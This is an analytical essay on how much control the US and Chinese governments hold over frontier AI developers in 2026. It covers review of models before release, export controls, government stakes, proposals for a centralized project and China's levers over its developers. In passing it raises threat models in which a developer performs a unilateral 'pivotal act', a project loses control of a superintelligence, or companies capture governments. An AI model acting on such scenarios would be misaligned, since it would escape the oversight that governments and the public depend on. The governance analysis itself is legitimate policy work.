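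If the Mythos announcement had given the government six weeks of warning before a developer could act alone, the executive order might have come just in time, but the export directive would have been late and the review framework at least seven weeks late. With six months of warning, all three would have been in time, but a law might not have been. The order of the delays matches the earlier guess. Officials can use an existing power within days, a new voluntary scheme takes months, and legislation takes longer still.

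The government could respond faster to a second emergency because officials now have a benchmark, agreed contacts at the companies and a precedent for using export controls. The GPT-5.6 episode supports this, since the government gave its input before the launch instead of after it. But the NSA and other agencies would have to recognise the next danger, which may have nothing to do with hacking.

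Courts worked much more slowly than officials. Lin's final ruling came 177 days after the March designation, and the appeals court's came 206 days after it. A judge can suspend a measure sooner, as Lin did, but the export controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days. A government can obtain commitments from a company well before a court decides whether the government's methods were lawful.

### Which rungs of control did the government reach?

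The government reached part of the lowest rung, visibility. Officials examined new models before release, and Anthropic promised to tell them about serious attempts to bypass its safeguards. But neither the June order nor the accord required companies to report large training runs or disclose which models they used internally, so the government might not learn about a dangerous system until its developer was ready to sell it.

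Officials also reached the next rung, conditional permission, at least for the two companies whose models they held back in June. They could delay a release and limit a model to approved users, two of the powers that define this rung. It is less clear how firmly they hold this position, because the public evidence covers a few weeks and the government depends on companies believing they would receive another export-control letter if they refused.

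There were elements of operational integration too. OpenAI agreed to provide AI on classified systems, the June memorandum pushed agencies to adopt the best models, and Anthropic offered the government staff and computing power. But Anthropic's computing power was for testing and research, and its offer gave officials no general right to put the state's work ahead of other customers'. The Pentagon meanwhile moved down this rung with Anthropic by removing its models. None of the measures in this record came near total nationalization. (Government shareholdings are a separate matter.)

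The 2026 record is good evidence that governments will notice an alarming model, treat it as a security matter and find some legal way to act. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could stop a company from acting alone. A company that intended to perform a pivotal act would not need to release its model to the public, so a government that controlled only releases might never get the chance to refuse permission.

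## Would a government own the leading AI companies or build its own project?

A government that owned or ran an AI developer could see a dangerous model develop during training, long before anyone wanted to sell it. It could buy shares in the existing companies, merge them into one state-led project, or start a public laboratory with its own staff and computers. In 2026 American politicians mostly discussed buying shares, which would be the easiest option to arrange but would give the state the least control.

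### Who wants public ownership?

The Miami Herald reported that the Trump administration had already invested in nearly a dozen companies since Trump returned to office, several of them in critical minerals. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July, which would make the stake the government bought for $8.9 billion worth more than $40 billion.

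In June 2026 Trump said he wanted Americans to be partners in the AI revolution. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasts his idea, in which companies would hand over stakes voluntarily, with a bill from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders wants the top AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in their own stock. The shares would go into a fund that pays its gains out to the public, and his office thinks the fund could reach $7 trillion.

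OpenAI made a much smaller offer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), the company proposed donating 5% of its shares to a public wealth fund and hoped other developers would do the same. A donation would require no government cash, but it is unclear whether Congress would have to approve it. Congress had at least provided the money the administration used to buy a stake in Intel. A person familiar with the OpenAI talks told Axios they were very preliminary.

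Anthropic does not seem to have made a similar offer. Freifeld and Alper reported for Reuters in July that, according to an unnamed source, the company and the administration had not discussed a stake. In October, Anthropic set up a fund and committed 5% of its shares to it (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a baseline. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund and decides how to spend the money, so neither the state nor the public gains ownership.

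David Sacks, although he advises Trump, has warned against government stakes in AI companies, partly because of what Democrats might do with them. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Some investors suspect that OpenAI is simply trying to please the administration. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, told Axios that a stake would give one company the government's endorsement and hurt competition between developers.

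The most serious safety objection to government ownership is the conflict of interest. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from its sales while also deciding whether to hold back its next model. If a delay cut the company's $852 billion valuation by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. That is a small sum for the US government, though it might still influence a president who said after the Intel deal that he "should be a stockbroker". The 50% stake in Sanders's plan would lose $42.6 billion, which would give officials a much stronger financial reason to approve a release unless the fund's managers were independent of the people who review models.

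### What would a small stake buy?

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November shows that an ordinary share can carry little power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. A trust elects the majority of the board through another special class of shares. Buyers on the stock market get Class A shares, which split the remaining 49.9% of the votes.

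If the government held 5% of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about 2.5% of the votes. Even if it bought all of them, the founders could outvote it, and the trust, whose power has no end date, would still choose most of the directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' votes follow the Class A vote if most of the founders cannot agree, and disappear once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

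A 5% stake in Anthropic would cost almost $90 billion, based on its value of about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). OpenAI's donation of shares would avoid that expense, but a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and nobody has settled whether the government's shares would carry votes. Sanders's 50% would be enough to control a company with ordinary shares, but it might not be enough at Anthropic unless the law also changed the special rights of the founders and the trust.

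A small shareholder does not normally get to see a model in training. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders can ask to inspect a company's books, but that right is unlikely to cover testing an unreleased system. A government can get more information by demanding it under the Defense Production Act than by owning 5% of the stock.

A golden share like the one in US Steel would be far more useful. Its terms could require the government's consent before a company starts a training run above a certain size, publishes its model weights or moves them abroad. It would not need to give the government a right to profits, just as the founders' share at Anthropic does not include one. The government got its rights over US Steel because Nippon Steel needed approval for the purchase, and it could bargain similarly with an AI company that needed electricity, land or an end to export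 controls. This would appeal to officials because an agreement the company had signed would be harder for it to challenge in court than a letter from the Commerce Department.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of "The Project"

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure location. He thought the companies would merge their work more or less voluntarily, without the state seizing them, and that their relationship with the government might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon.

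In a 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which cites the report, describes how the government might create such a project without buying any companies. If the government used the Defense Production Act to reserve most of the advanced chips for its own project, private companies could no longer train frontier models and would have good reason to join. It is doubtful whether a president could do this without support from Congress or the courts.

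The first part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up well, since Mythos alarmed officials in the spring of 2026, at the early end of his range. The rest shows little sign of happening, because the companies still compete with one another and supervise their own training. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump told TIME magazine in September that he would not nationalize the leading laboratories but "might" take shares in them.

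His deadline is still up to two years away, and the description is loose enough that a large defence contract shared among several companies might count. A fairer test is whether the government decides which of the largest training runs go ahead. As far as outsiders know, it does not decide this for any of them.

### The Manhattan Project and private AI spending

The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Fortune reports that Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, about 16 times as much. The American economy was much smaller in the 1940s, so it is fairer to compare shares of national output. The bomb cost almost 0.9% of one year's output, which would be about $280 billion today, or about half of the most Anthropic plans to spend.

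Investors are already paying for AI data centres, which weakens the analogy with the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the government had to fund uranium plants because no private investor would have paid for plants with a single possible customer. A state-led AI project would have to offer the companies something other than money, such as protection from spies, quick permits for power stations, or the authority to pool chips that belong to competitors.

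Frontier AI may still become too expensive for private companies. Belfield (2024) estimated in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the cluster for a leading training run in 2030 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which even the largest companies would find hard to risk. Some people have speculated about a trillion-dollar cluster that would use a fifth of American electricity. Belfield expected that only a state could build it.

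The Manhattan Project's timetable is more discouraging than its price. The army took charge nearly three years after Roosevelt received Einstein's letter in October 1939, and the first test came almost three years after that. If the United States took Mythos as its warning about AI in April 2026 and moved at the same pace, it would have a full-sized project in early 2029 and a result around the beginning of 2032. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before such a project would reach full size.

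The Manhattan Project spent more than 90% of its money on plants and fissile material, and building the plants took much of its time. AI companies have already built the equivalent of those plants, so a government in a hurry would do better to merge existing companies than to start from scratch.

### Why the Genesis Mission is not a frontier project

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a public AI project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Under the order, the Department of Energy connects its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. Researchers use the platform to train AI models for science and to build agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The subjects include fusion, new materials, biotechnology and semiconductors.

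This large research programme is meant to apply AI to science. The order does not direct anyone to train the most capable general-purpose model. It also gives the department no power over the private companies that do, and the programme depends on separate funding from Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 24 organisations that signed up as partners in December 2025, so the government was relying on the same companies that a rival public laboratory would have to outperform.

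The department's computers are also too small for the job. Shortly before the order, it announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it called the largest AI supercomputer in its laboratories. In the same month, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. The two kinds of chip are not equivalent, but with a gap this large, the difference doesn't matter much.

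A newcomer with enough money can catch up with the leading AI companies. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in early 2025 it released a model close to the best of the time. But Musk could hire whom he liked and set their pay, while most federal salaries are capped well below $300,000. The government could get around the cap by paying a contractor to run the laboratory, as it has done at Los Alamos since 1943. It would still have to compete for the same few researchers as everyone else, and Meta's experience suggests that high pay does not guarantee a leading model.

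### Would one project be safer than several?

Arguments for centralization usually start with the risk that model weights will be stolen. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. A single project would also leave spies with fewer targets. Suppose that each of three companies has a 20% chance of losing its best model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, compared with 20% for a single project that faces the same risk as each company.

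But spies would put all their effort into that one project, and the government could help protect three companies without merging them. If its help halved the risk at each company, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 27%. So the companies could get a good part of the security benefit without centralization, if they accept the inconvenience. *Should there be just one Western AGI project?*, an essay from Forethought, reaches a similarly uncertain conclusion about security.

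Merging would also bring the companies' chips and researchers together. In a simple model where research speed is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute, merging three equal companies triples both inputs and so triples the speed. The real gain would be smaller, because the companies already learn from one another and a single organisation would probably try fewer different ideas. Some researchers would also leave, although they would have no frontier competitor in the country to join. A faster project would get further ahead of China, but it would give Congress, the courts and other governments less time to respond.

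A government project with a long lead could, in principle, slow down when its systems became dangerous. American companies cannot easily do this now, because each fears falling behind the others. But whether a project would slow down depends on why the government founded it, and the US-China commission wanted one for "racing to" AGI. A project with that mission might try to keep its whole lead instead of using some of it to slow down.

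*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that an American race to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. If so, China might attack or sabotage an American project before it succeeded. The project might also lose control of the superintelligence it built. And if it did succeed, the power it gave to a few people could undermine the democracy it was supposed to protect.

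The argument is strong against people who make both assumptions, as Aschenbrenner does. It is weaker against centralization in particular, because private companies can race too, and China may not care much whether the American lab that alarms it is private or state-owned. Forethought thinks centralization would reduce racing among Western companies but might intensify the race with China, and it is unsure which effect is larger.

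Forethought is much less uncertain about its main worry, concentration of power. When several companies have similar models, customers can switch, outside researchers can compare results, and no one group controls all of the strongest systems. A single project would remove these checks, and whoever ran it, including officials, could misuse it. Forethought therefore tentatively concludes that centralizing would be a bad idea.

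Some of the checks could go inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protected channels for staff to dissent and a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of a new model. The project would also have an emergency reporting system modelled on one that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time a critical warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These measures would help if the leaders wanted to hear bad news, but they would be less reliable against a president determined to ignore or replace the board, and there would be no rival developer to fall back on.

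On balance, the arguments favour having the government protect several companies rather than merging them. The risk of theft is the best reason to centralize, but the government can reduce that risk in other ways, and it is hard to think of a substitute for having more than one developer.

### An allied project or open investment

Belfield wants a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, on the model of the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft, and countries that paid more towards its development got more work and earlier deliveries. For AI, the Netherlands could contribute chip-making machines, Taiwan chips, Canada cheap electricity, and Britain researchers. Belfield ranks the partnership against private and national projects, with 1 as the best score:

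| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The scores are one person's judgement, and ranks do not show how large the differences are. The allied project ranks first on everything except security and feasibility, but a plan that governments are unlikely to adopt may not be worth much. Belfield's best answer to this objection is that the allies have some leverage because the United States needs their factories and machines.

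The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for allies. Britain joined it, and a 1943 agreement barred either country from using the bomb without the other's consent. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain. An ally that gave up its own AI effort for a share in an American one would want better guarantees than Britain had.

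Bostrom instead proposes leaving development with companies and letting people worldwide invest in them. In his open global investment model, foreigners who own part of the leading developer would share in its success and have less reason to attack or race against it. The host government would regulate the company and protect the investors' property. The model needs no new institution, which makes it much easier to start than an allied project.

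Anthropic's listing was a partial step towards Bostrom's model. The company offered 980 million shares, a little over 5% of the total, but they carried too few votes to decide anything. The model also depends on foreigners believing that the United States will honour their claims when they become extremely valuable. A one-time 50% tax paid in stock would give them reason to doubt that, whatever its merits at home. Dividends also may not reassure a foreign government that fears for its survival.

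### Which route is likeliest?

A small public stake with few or no votes seems most likely. The president likes the idea, OpenAI has offered one, and the government wouldn't have to run a company. It would change who profits from AI more than who controls it. Officials would keep using contracts, export rules and informal pressure for control, perhaps with a golden share in a company that badly needs the government's help.

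A megaproject is less likely in the next two years, and if one happens it will probably be a merger or a consortium run through defence contracts. Belfield considers outright nationalization very unlikely because of its cost, the legal resistance and the government's inexperience in running industries. At recent valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI alone are worth about $2.6 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year. A new public laboratory would cost much less at first but would probably arrive too late.

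A financial crash could make it cheaper for a government to take over an AI company. When General Motors needed emergency loans in 2009, US officials were able to force out its chief executive before the Treasury became its owner. The Treasury came to own about 61% of the carmaker after it went bankrupt that year, but it left daily management to the company and sold its last shares in 2013, at a loss of roughly $11 billion. An AI developer that ran out of money could become similarly dependent on the government. But investors would be most likely to abandon it if progress had disappointed them, and the government would then have less reason to want it.

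Government control would seem more urgent if China stole the weights of the best American model. Officials could argue that companies had failed to protect their models, and Congress might agree to move the work into government facilities. A state-led merger of China's own developers would also add urgency. So would one American company pulling far ahead of the rest, because the Pentagon would have no comparable supplier to turn to if that company refused its terms.

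## How much control does the Chinese state have over its AI developers?

Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies, like their American competitors. Alibaba is a publicly traded internet group, Moonshot is a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models, and DeepSeek belongs mostly to its founder, the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng. But Chinese officials have more ways to influence these companies than American officials have to influence Anthropic or OpenAI. They use some of these methods openly, under published rules. Outsiders know about others only from news reports that cite unnamed sources, and early reports of this kind have sometimes been wrong.

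### Registration and data reviews

Since August 2023, companies have had to register any generative AI service that could sway public opinion before offering it to people in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, registers services after a security assessment that mostly concerns the content of a model's answers. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers put at least 1,000 sampled questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from a separate list that it is not supposed to answer. Chinese companies go through this process routinely.

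Officials may also delay a product for reasons unrelated to its answers. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that the company would supply AI for Apple's iPhones in China. In June the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up approval because of the trade dispute with the United States, but the report relied on unnamed sources, and the reason for the delay is not on the public record.

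The registration rule exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so on paper a Chinese developer can use a powerful model internally without registering it, much as an American one can. But the CAC has other ways to find out about such a model. It controls what data may leave the country, and it can summon a company or order a product off the market without going to court.

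The Chinese state apparently summoned several AI developers in September 2026. On September 10, Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese developers of passing their customers' requests to Claude to collect answers they could use to train their own models. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at roughly 190 million exchanges, more than 151 million of them from Alibaba. Within two weeks, according to unnamed sources, the Cyberspace Administration of China had summoned all seven and was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that may have reached Anthropic. Alibaba was not the focus, despite its much larger total.

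Neither company has confirmed the investigation. If the account is right, the regulator acted quickly, but only after an American company published what the Chinese companies were doing. Registration had not given officials a good view of how these developers worked day to day.

### Party organisations, special shares and state investors

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, and company law requires the company to let it operate. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company it usually has no formal vote, but it gives officials a way to pass on priorities and hear about the staff. Alibaba had a Party committee long before it made AI models. There is no public example from 2025 or 2026 of a Party committee overruling managers at Alibaba, DeepSeek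 or Moonshot on a question about AI, so it is hard to tell how much these committees matter.

The state can also buy a very small stake with special rights, the Chinese counterpart of the golden share in US Steel. In 2021 a state entity took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A fund linked to the CAC took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Both companies distribute news and video, and the state seems to have mainly wanted influence over content.

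The closest case at an AI startup is the national AI fund's purchase of about 0.28% of DeepSeek. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports the purchase, citing company records from July. A stake that small carries almost no votes, so it would give the state real power only if it came with special rights, and none are publicly known.

Larger sums of state money have followed. In March 2025, officials announced a state venture fund for advanced technology that they expected to bring in $138 billion (Nover, *China announces a state-backed AI fund*). *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), which also relies on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot has taken money from Beijing and Shanghai state funds and the state telecoms company China Mobile.

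State investors supplied 2% of DeepSeek's first funding round and about 27% of its second, according to details that The Information obtained and 凤凰网 summarised in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Company records confirm part of this. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) lists the 31 investors in the partnership that DeepSeek used for the second round. China Mobile and a subsidiary of the state-controlled broker CITIC Securities each supplied 7.7% of the partnership's capital, and China Telecom supplied about 2.9%, for a total of about 18%.

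Even the higher figure gives the state only a small part of DeepSeek. The second round reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of about 615.5 billion, so investors in that round got about 17% of the company. If state investors supplied 27% of the money, their share was about 4.6%. Adding the first-round stake brings the state's total to roughly 5%, about the same share that OpenAI offered Washington in its own company.

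The state investors in the second round don't control the votes that go with their money. Liang keeps control of DeepSeek through a company he owns almost entirely, which manages the partnership. The title of Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, suggests that the first round had a similar effect. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the state's chip-industry fund was leading that round, but later records show that Tencent and the battery maker CATL put in far more than the state did.

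The state also has influence beyond its shareholder votes. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a stock-market listing in Shanghai, which would need approval from state regulators. A founder who wants that approval has a reason to listen to officials even if the state owns no shares in the company.

### Chips and computing power

US export rules have made the best Nvidia chips scarce in China, so Chinese officials gain influence over developers by deciding who may buy them. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip. Two months later the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the CAC had told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. In January 2026 Reuters' sources said that officials had approved purchases of the more powerful H200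 by a few developers, including DeepSeek, but were still working out the conditions. If so, the state was allocating imported compute among developers.

Government guidance on chips can slow a developer down. According to another Financial Times report from August 2025, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The company ran into persistent technical problems, went back to Nvidia's chips for training and released the model later than planned. DeepSeek did not confirm this, but it is a plausible example of the government's goal of a strong domestic chip industry conflicting with its goal of strong AI models.

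The state is also building its own computing capacity. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that supervises China's largest state-owned enterprises is pushing them to invest in compute and support AI projects. A developer that trains in a state company's data centre depends on that company for electricity, chips and physical security. Officials could get at the model weights more easily there than in a building the developer owned.

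### What happens to people and companies that try to leave?

Manus, which makes AI agents, tried to become a foreign company. According to Fortune (2026), Manus moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and Meta announced in December that it was buying the company. Chinese regulators began a review in January on the grounds that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March they stopped its two co-founders from leaving China. On April 27, the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the $2 billion purchase (The Next Web, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*).

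By then the deal seems to have closed, and Meta had begun adding Manus's technology to its products. A person briefed on the order told the Financial Times that unwinding a completed deal is hard and that the main aim was to prevent similar ones, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But the deal was still unwound. In June, early investors including Tencent planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering a new structure incorporated in China. By September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

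Beijing stopped Meta, one of the largest companies in America, from buying Manus, even though Manus had its headquarters in Singapore. Beijing's strongest leverage was probably that the founders were in China. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said the lesson for other founders was that "if you start in China, you stay in China", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

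Since September 15, 2026, a regulation has let officials stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security. In practice, travel restrictions may go further than the regulation. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) summarises Bloomberg reports, based on unnamed sources, that some leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval before they travel. The requirement reportedly now extends to some executives' spouses and children, even for short trips. It is not a complete ban, and Bloomberg did not know whether it covers the families of all restricted staff.

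Officials have moved more cautiously on models. According to sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), they discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai in July, partly because Mythos had alarmed them. The draft export rules of October 16 were milder. They add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies are banned from exporting or need permission to export. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the outright bans include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

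China's draft export rules exclude access over the internet, so foreigners could still use Chinese models that way, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). By contrast, the US Commerce Department in June treated giving a foreigner access to Anthropic's models as an export. The Chinese draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and papers, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Companies would register new open releases and get a licence automatically.

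According to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The licence is automatic, so it doesn't stop anything today, but once every developer has to register, officials can make it less automatic whenever a model worries them.

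### How the state subdued Alibaba

The campaign against China's internet companies from 2020 to 2022 is the best evidence of how fast the state can overpower a large private company. On October 24, 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised the country's financial regulators in a public speech. Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, was about to raise roughly $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history. Authorities halted the listing on November 3, ten days after the speech and two days before trading was due to start. The competition regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba on December 24 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) the following April. Ma stayed out of public view for about three months, and in 2023 he gave up control of Ant.

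Other companies soon had similar trouble. Four days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in mid-2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi later left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan after a cybersecurity review.

The state subdued Alibaba without owning it, but the campaign was expensive. Alibaba's market value fell from more than $800 billion in October 2020 to less than $200 billion two years later. The fine was less than half a percent of that loss. Pandemic lockdowns, a weak economy, the threat of removal from American stock exchanges and investors' fear of what officials might do next all contributed to the rest. Private companies became less willing to invest, and the government spent the following years trying to restore their confidence. In February 2025 Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with business leaders, including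 Ma and Liang Wenfeng.

The campaign strongly supports the premise that companies cannot resist the state, at least in China. It is less informative about whether officials would notice a dangerous AI model in time. A stock-market listing is public and needs official permission, so the authorities knew when and where to stop it. They could legally stop a developer from using a model internally just as easily, but they would first have to know the model existed.

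### Nationalized in all but name?

Many American analysts think China's private AI developers are already effectively nationalized, according to The Cairo Review. The case for this view is that no court or legislature is likely to protect a company that defies the Party leadership. Private ownership matters little if officials can block a company's sale, stop its founders from travelling and decide which chips it buys.

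According to the Cairo Review, Beijing steers its developers and avoids seizing them. Frontier AI depends on competition, quick product decisions and engineers who could work elsewhere, so a seized developer could fall behind in China, as in the United States. Beijing also has less need for ownership than Washington might, because it has so many other ways to influence developers.

Three policy documents allow a partial test of these views. The Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect in May 2025, promises private companies fair competition and lets capable ones lead major national research projects, which fits the steering view. It also requires them to support the Party's leadership and provides for Party organisations inside them. The state may take their property in the public interest if it follows legal procedures and pays fair compensation. A company can't count on a Chinese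 court to enforce those conditions against the central government, so the law is better evidence of Beijing's current aims than of limits on its power.

The government launched the "AI Plus" programme in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science and public services. It wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. For that it needs many suppliers selling cheap models to ordinary customers, and a single secret project would be a poor way to get them. Of the three documents, the AI Plus programme fits the steering view best.

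The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is more ambiguous. It includes government purchases and leasing of computing power, evaluation of models, risk management throughout a model's life, and national monitoring and dispatch of computing power. Dispatching computing power means directing work to particular data centres, much as a grid operator directs electricity. Officials could use such a system to help small developers find spare capacity, or to cut off a developer that disobeyed them, without any change in ownership.

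The Chinese state decides whether an AI service may launch in China and whether foreigners may buy its developer, and it increasingly influences where key staff may travel. Developers still seem to decide what to train, whom to hire and whether to publish their weights. Liang's control of DeepSeek is one sign of this. Another is that, by Anthropic's account, seven companies were separately harvesting answers from the same American model. A central planner would be unlikely to have them duplicate this work, or to send Chinese users' data to an American company in the process.

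Military work is harder to judge, because secret work would be difficult for outsiders to detect in either country. According to the Cairo Review, there is no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved with the armed forces, whereas the Pentagon and the NSA use American models. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, but did not publish the evidence.

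On the public record, steering better describes China in 2026. The other view is more useful for predicting what would happen in an emergency, because the same officials could take over many more decisions within days, with little legal resistance.

### What would push Beijing to ownership?

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. The first is a developer becoming indispensable and resisting guidance, especially on military or security matters. The second is a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack using a Chinese model or political unrest that censors can't contain. The third is a war or acute crisis, for example over Taiwan. The fourth is an American developer crossing a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's. The fifth is loss of control over compute, perhaps because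 developers have moved training to foreign data centres.

The American threshold is the most important of these for a gradual takeoff, because it could be met without any Chinese company doing anything wrong. Mythos came close enough to meeting it that officials discussed new restrictions with developers, but they responded with draft export rules and did not change the developers' ownership. The Cairo Review expects this pattern to continue, with tighter licences, compulsory government access and partnerships with state companies before any seizure.

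Seizing AI developers might hurt China less than it would hurt the United States, because travel controls make it harder for researchers who resign to take their knowledge to a foreign company. Researchers could still move to another Chinese developer, or stay and work with less enthusiasm, and the state can't easily compel creative work.

### China and the United States on the ladder

The two countries have reached different places on the ladder, as this comparison for late 2026 shows:

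| Rung | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Companies submit new models for review voluntarily | Companies must register public AI services, and regulators can summon them |
| Conditional permission | Officials have held back a few models | Routine for launches at home; also covers foreign takeovers and some staff travel |
| Operational integration | Defence and intelligence agencies use leading models | State companies supply money and compute; the military role is unclear |
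| Ownership | No stake in a leading developer | About 5% of DeepSeek, with the founder in control |

China is clearly ahead of the United States on conditional permission. The United States may be ahead on operational integration, which is surprising if one thinks of Chinese developers as arms of the state. Neither government is close to total nationalization.

Chinese officials also act quickly when they can tell a company what to do, but a general rule takes them months, as it does in Washington. They stopped Ant's listing in ten days, about the time between the Pentagon's demand and the order removing Claude. Manus took longer, and the order to undo its sale came four months after the sale was announced. The draft export rules appeared about six months after Mythos and were open for public comment until November 15.

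The Chinese and American governments also both have weak formal control over AI models before release. A Chinese developer would be much less likely than an American one to defy its government successfully, but it might have a similar chance of keeping a new model secret for the first few months.

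## Could AI companies outgrow or capture the states meant to control them?

The argument that states will take charge depends on companies being unable to resist. A company that openly defied Washington or Beijing would very probably lose, but it has less confrontational options. It might move to a friendlier country or grow so rich that no government could match its resources. It might also win enough influence over officials that they stop wanting to control it, or make the government so dependent on its systems that officials are afraid to act against it. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where companies lobby and fund election campaigns in the open.

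### When would a company's revenue pass the government's?

Anthropic is a good test of the first possibility because it is growing fast and has recently published its accounts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives its run-rate revenue, which is roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), the figure rose by $10 billion in October alone, which is growth of 14.1% in a month. The federal government collects roughly $5.5 trillion a year, about 68 times as much. If Anthropic kept growing by 14.1% a month, it would catch up in

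ln(68) / ln(1.141) ≈ 32 months,

or around the end of June 2029. Federal revenue would also grow in the meantime, but at 4% a year that delays the date by only about a month.

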